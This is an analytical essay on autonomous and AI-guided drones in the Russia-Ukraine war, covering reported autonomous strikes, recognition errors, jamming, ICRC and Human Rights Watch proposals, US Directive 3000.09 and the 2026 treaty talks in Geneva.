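The most direct report of software choosing whom to kill concerns a test in 2024. A Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the account from New Scientist, adds that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The account rests on the manufacturer's word, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described it as unconfirmed in August.

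At first, no weapon in use combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot, although each ability existed separately, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews. Ukraine has also used small swarms. In the missions that The Decoder describes, a person marks the area to attack, and two armed drones then settle between themselves which one strikes and when. If the marked area contains several possible targets, the software may also be choosing what to attack.

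Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, loitering munitions with a range of over 200 km, in the three months to September, a defence source told Janes (2026). Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the Hornet's system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this doesn't establish whether a person approved each strike. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes AI targeting systems as Ukraine's main innovation of 2025. In these systems, software finds possible targets and an operator confirms them. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its medium-range drones identify targets during the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). If an operator has to confirm targets that late, the drone needs a link to the operator from deep behind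 Russian lines.

Russia has moved in the same direction. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not prove that Russia used that ability that day. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

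Software now seems to commonly find targets and steer drones into them. It is not publicly known how often it also chooses targets without anyone checking.

### Why full autonomy has been slow to arrive

Recognition is the main technical obstacle. In the Modern War Institute collection, Jules Hurst argues that recognition software is reliable only in conditions that resemble its training examples. He cites a Google program that identified vehicles on a road but made startling errors when the vehicles were on their sides. Wrecked and overturned vehicles are common on a battlefield. Hurst adds that software lacks the context to detect its own mistakes, so it will keep repeating them.

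Even a fairly accurate program can pick wrong targets when most of the objects in view are harmless. Suppose a search area contains 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 90% of the tanks but mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. It will pick out 9 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so nearly a third of its attacks would be on civilians. Having a pilot mark the tank first removes most of that risk, which is why terminal guidance spread sooner than target selection.

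Both armies also try to fool the software. They set out inflatable tanks and false guns, and hide real ones under camouflage. CSIS claims that AI can detect some of this deception, but it also lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software. Engineers have to keep retraining their programs on new pictures. Fog, snow and darkness also make the camera images less clear.

Friendly fire makes the problem worse. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed armour, civilian trucks and similar quadcopters, and their soldiers look much alike from above. An order to destroy everything can make sense only where a commander is sure that no friendly troops or civilians are present, but small infantry groups often hold positions among the enemy's.

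Cost is a weaker objection than it was. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a terminal-guidance module for about $50 to $100. But software that searches for targets generally needs better cameras and more powerful computers, which a self-destroying drone loses on every flight. Bryan Sardoch, who works for a US-Ukrainian drone developer, told The Kyiv Independent that he would rather have several thousand cheap drones than spend the same money on Skydio's advanced ones.

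Autonomy also does not help against guns and missiles. Only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range attack drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to a RUSI study covered in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

### Where the alternatives run out

Supporters of autonomy can reply that cable and better radios work mainly near the front or on expensive aircraft. No practical reel of fibre is long enough to reach an oil refinery 1,000 km away. CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide, and that some do so by comparing camera images with stored maps along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints.

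But long range alone only requires a drone to navigate on board, not to select its own target. A refinery doesn't move, so planners can choose it weeks ahead. CSIS credits the Lyutyi drone with up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, and one Lyutyi operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. Despite the distance, an operator controls most of the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how they maintain the control link.

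The reply is stronger for moving targets at middle distances. A truck on a supply road 100 km behind the front may have moved by the time a drone arrives, so an operator or the drone's software has to find it then. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 that analysts could assess. It argues that Russian jamming has not kept pace with such drones. It overstates the case when it says they are immune to jamming because they need no link, since any drone whose operator must confirm the target still needs one. The strikes show that semi-autonomous drones can do damage where an ordinary radio link or a cable would struggle.

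Operating large numbers of drones is a separate problem from jamming. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and CSIS describes replacing them with machines as an existential necessity for its army. Terminal guidance shortens training to between half an hour and a day, so more people can become pilots. But CSIS found only small experiments with true swarms, and a person still has to find and mark each target, so Luckey's argument about numbers still applies.

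## Arms-control objections and the rules for weapons that lose contact

Most proposals for controlling autonomous weapons rely partly on a person who can watch the weapon and stop it. Jamming can cut the link to that person after launch, so the rules also have to cover what the weapon may do alone. The main proposals come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and from two campaign groups, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also wants a treaty. The US military has its own policy, which covers the weapons it buys from Anduril.

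### What the critics object to

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. The ICRC (2021) bases its position on this difficulty of predicting and limiting the weapon's effects. The user sets a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and the weapon attacks whatever matches it. Software can mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank, as the Ukrainian experience shows, but the objection would still apply if recognition were perfect. The weapon may correctly identify a tank and attack it while the crew is climbing out to surrender, or while it is parked beside a clinic.

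The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect, and take precautions. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC cites a 2023 finding by government experts that complying with all three requirements takes control over the weapon. The second is the hardest to delegate to software, because the value of destroying one tank depends on the state of the battle. A commander can make that judgment before launch, but only based on conditions at that time.

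Precautions include calling off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot with live video can do this, but without a link, nobody learns that the scene has changed. Defenders of autonomy can fairly answer that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or two near where it was aimed, while a loitering munition may search for an hour. A drone in the last seconds of terminal guidance is much more like the shell.

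Human Rights Watch has long argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. Criminal law mostly punishes those who intended a crime or knowingly risked it. If a drone sent to attack tanks hits a bus, neither the commander nor the programmer intended it. This argument is persuasive for errors that nobody could have foreseen, but weaker where testing has shown how often the software goes wrong, because a commander who knows that a third of the attacks in an area would hit civilians is reckless to launch. Luckey's trust in courts-martial is reasonable in that case.

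In a joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross." This is an objection to machines targeting people at all, so better software cannot resolve it. The objection has less force against a weapon that attacks only radars or empty vehicles.

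The ICRC (2026) warned in March that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what those weapons may attack. A drone that searches a road for tanks is an example of this change.

### Total bans and the two-part approach

When the Stop Killer Robots campaign began in 2013, it wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Luckey usually argues against demands like this. A total ban that used the broad definition of an autonomous weapon would also cover ship defences that navies have operated for decades.

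The ICRC wants something narrower. Its aim, the ICRC (2026) wrote in an August advocacy paper, "is not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to keep armies from using the worst of them. The approach has two parts. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the 2021 position recommends a combination of limits:

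- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by their nature
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present
- on the human role, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off

In a working paper from the same month, the ICRC (2026) kept the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. This proposal could allow most of the ship defences Luckey mentions, so his examples of autonomous weapons already in service are a much weaker argument against it than against a total ban.

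Jamming interferes mainly with the fourth limit, human supervision. The position describes a combination of limits, so it can be read in two ways. It may require an autonomous weapon to break off its attack when its link fails, because people must be able to intervene throughout, or it may let the weapon continue if the limits on target, area and time are tight enough to make up for the lost supervision. The difference is large for a weapon meant to work under jamming.

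### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It doesn't require a human in the loop either. The general standard in the 2023 version is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and they can exercise some of that judgment before launch.

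The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the difference is who judges the target. A drone can therefore fly, search and steer by itself and still be semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator," but this changes little because the new text defines an operator as a person.

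The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish an attack it had been ordered to make, but could not look for another target.

The policy section of the 2023 text no longer contains that sentence. Semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt from a special review by senior officials only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review. The practical result is similar. The Pentagon can field a drone with that fallback only if senior officials approve it before formal development and again before it enters service.

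The 2023 policy has no general rule that weapons that select their own targets must stop when they lose contact. Testing must instead give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so it must stop if it has run out of time or strayed outside its area, but it may carry on while it is within both limits.

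Testers must also try the weapon against an adaptive enemy using realistic countermeasures, which would plainly include jamming. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive itself lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That provision is harder to meet without a link to the drone, because the drone's own software then has to detect that something is wrong, and recognition software is poor at detecting its own mistakes.

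Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships by attacking objects rather than people. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, including over a wire. Most fibre-optic drones would probably count as hand-guided munitions.

This policy was under revision in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon AI memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

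Congress may write part of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and responsibility. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill would not define the human judgment it calls for, so it would leave mostly unsettled what a weapon may do when it loses contact.

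### A drone 10 km from a column of vehicles

Suppose a loitering munition flying at 100 km/h loses contact 10 km from the last reported position of a column of vehicles. It needs six minutes to get there. By then, a column moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 3 km of that position, a circle of about 28 square km. Half an hour after the link failed, the circle covers about 700 square km. Roads would narrow the search a good deal, but the area and the number of other vehicles the drone might meet still grow quickly with time, so a time limit serves much the same purpose as a limit on area.

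Ten kilometres is also well beyond the 1 to 2 km at which Ukrainian terminal guidance can usually recognise a vehicle, so the drone has not locked on to anything. Even if a person chose this column from reconnaissance pictures before launch, the software has to find it again.

| Rules | A person picked this column before launch | The software must pick the target |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on autonomous weapons | May attack if it only returns to the chosen column | May not attack |
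| ICRC's two-part approach | May attack under the ordinary law of war, with the extra limits if it finds the column by a general profile | May attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and civilian presence, and perhaps not without supervision |
| 2012 directive, semi-autonomous drones (cancelled) | May attack | May not attack |
| 2023 directive | May attack, with no senior review of the weapon | May attack if senior officials approved the weapon and it stays within its time and area |

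Every entry also assumes that the attack is otherwise lawful. In the table's first column, finding the vehicles again can amount to choosing new ones. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* addresses this problem for fire-and-forget munitions, which find their target after launch. It counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that only the chosen targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. A drone sent after a lone column of vehicles on an empty road six minutes away probably meets that test, but the same drone with the same orders probably does not on a busy supply route half an hour later.

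If the software must choose the target, the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, matters most. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry shells can be a lawful target, but only because of its use, which a camera often can't see. Both armies in Ukraine use such lorries, so the restriction would prevent some militarily useful attacks unless a person confirmed the target. Civilians would still face some risk, for example if a family car were driving between two tanks.

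Russia may already have a weapon of the kind described in the table's last column. Just Security reports that Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a loitering munition that operates without a radio link and can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets by itself. Under the ICRC's approach, its legality would depend on the limits Russian crews set before launch, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

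### Whether such rules reward the jammer

Luckey replies to the critics that a rule requiring a link lets whoever can jam the link win. In the example, a jammer with a range of 10 km would protect the column from every drone that had to turn back on losing contact, and its crew would not need to shoot any down. This is a sound objection to any rule that allows an attack only while the link works. Such rules include the strict reading of the ICRC's supervision requirement for autonomous weapons and any promise of a kill switch that must work until impact.

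The critics' best answer is that their rules mostly don't require a weapon to stay in contact with its operator. None of the rules in the table requires a link for the final attack on a target that a person has properly chosen, and the ICRC would let software attack some targets by itself. Luckey's jamming argument therefore works against a general requirement for remote control, but it does not show that software must be allowed to pick targets among civilian traffic.

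Critics accept that armies would lose some opportunities to make those attacks. The law of war already requires commanders to give up attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, even when they would help win the battle. Luckey's argument that defeat would be worse than the software's mistakes may hold in an invasion, but permissions given to a weapon in an emergency tend to stay in place after the emergency ends.

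Another answer, that a treaty would restrict both sides, is less convincing because a side that ignored the rules could jam its opponent's drones and send out its own to choose targets. Compliance would be difficult to verify, since the same drone can run software that does or doesn't choose targets. A commentary in Asia Times responds to the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable by arguing that binding rules become inevitable because they are necessary, but necessity has not been enough to produce a treaty so far. The ICRC makes a more practical case to manufacturers, that clear rules would spare them costly redesigns and legal risk.

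### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a negotiation. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to finish a binding agreement by 2026.

Votes in the UN General Assembly suggest wide support for action on autonomous weapons. After the appeal, 152 states voted for a resolution on the subject. A later resolution had 161 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots, and one in November 2025 had 156. These votes overstate support for binding rules, because the resolutions do not commit any state to a treaty. A better measure is the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate based on the text the convention's expert group was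 drafting (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the report contains elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature," meaning that states agreed on possible content without agreeing that it should become law. The ICRC (2026) had backed the draft elements in August but argued that a treaty would need several more.

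The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and could have turned these elements into a negotiating mandate. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but a mandate needed consensus. The convention's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate and again called for a treaty.

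Supporters could try to bypass the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing written before the conference, describes how a majority of states could call a negotiating conference. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the consensus process, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could put pressure on other armies to follow its standard, but it would bind only the states that joined. For now, what a US drone may do after losing contact depends on the general law of war and Pentagon policy.
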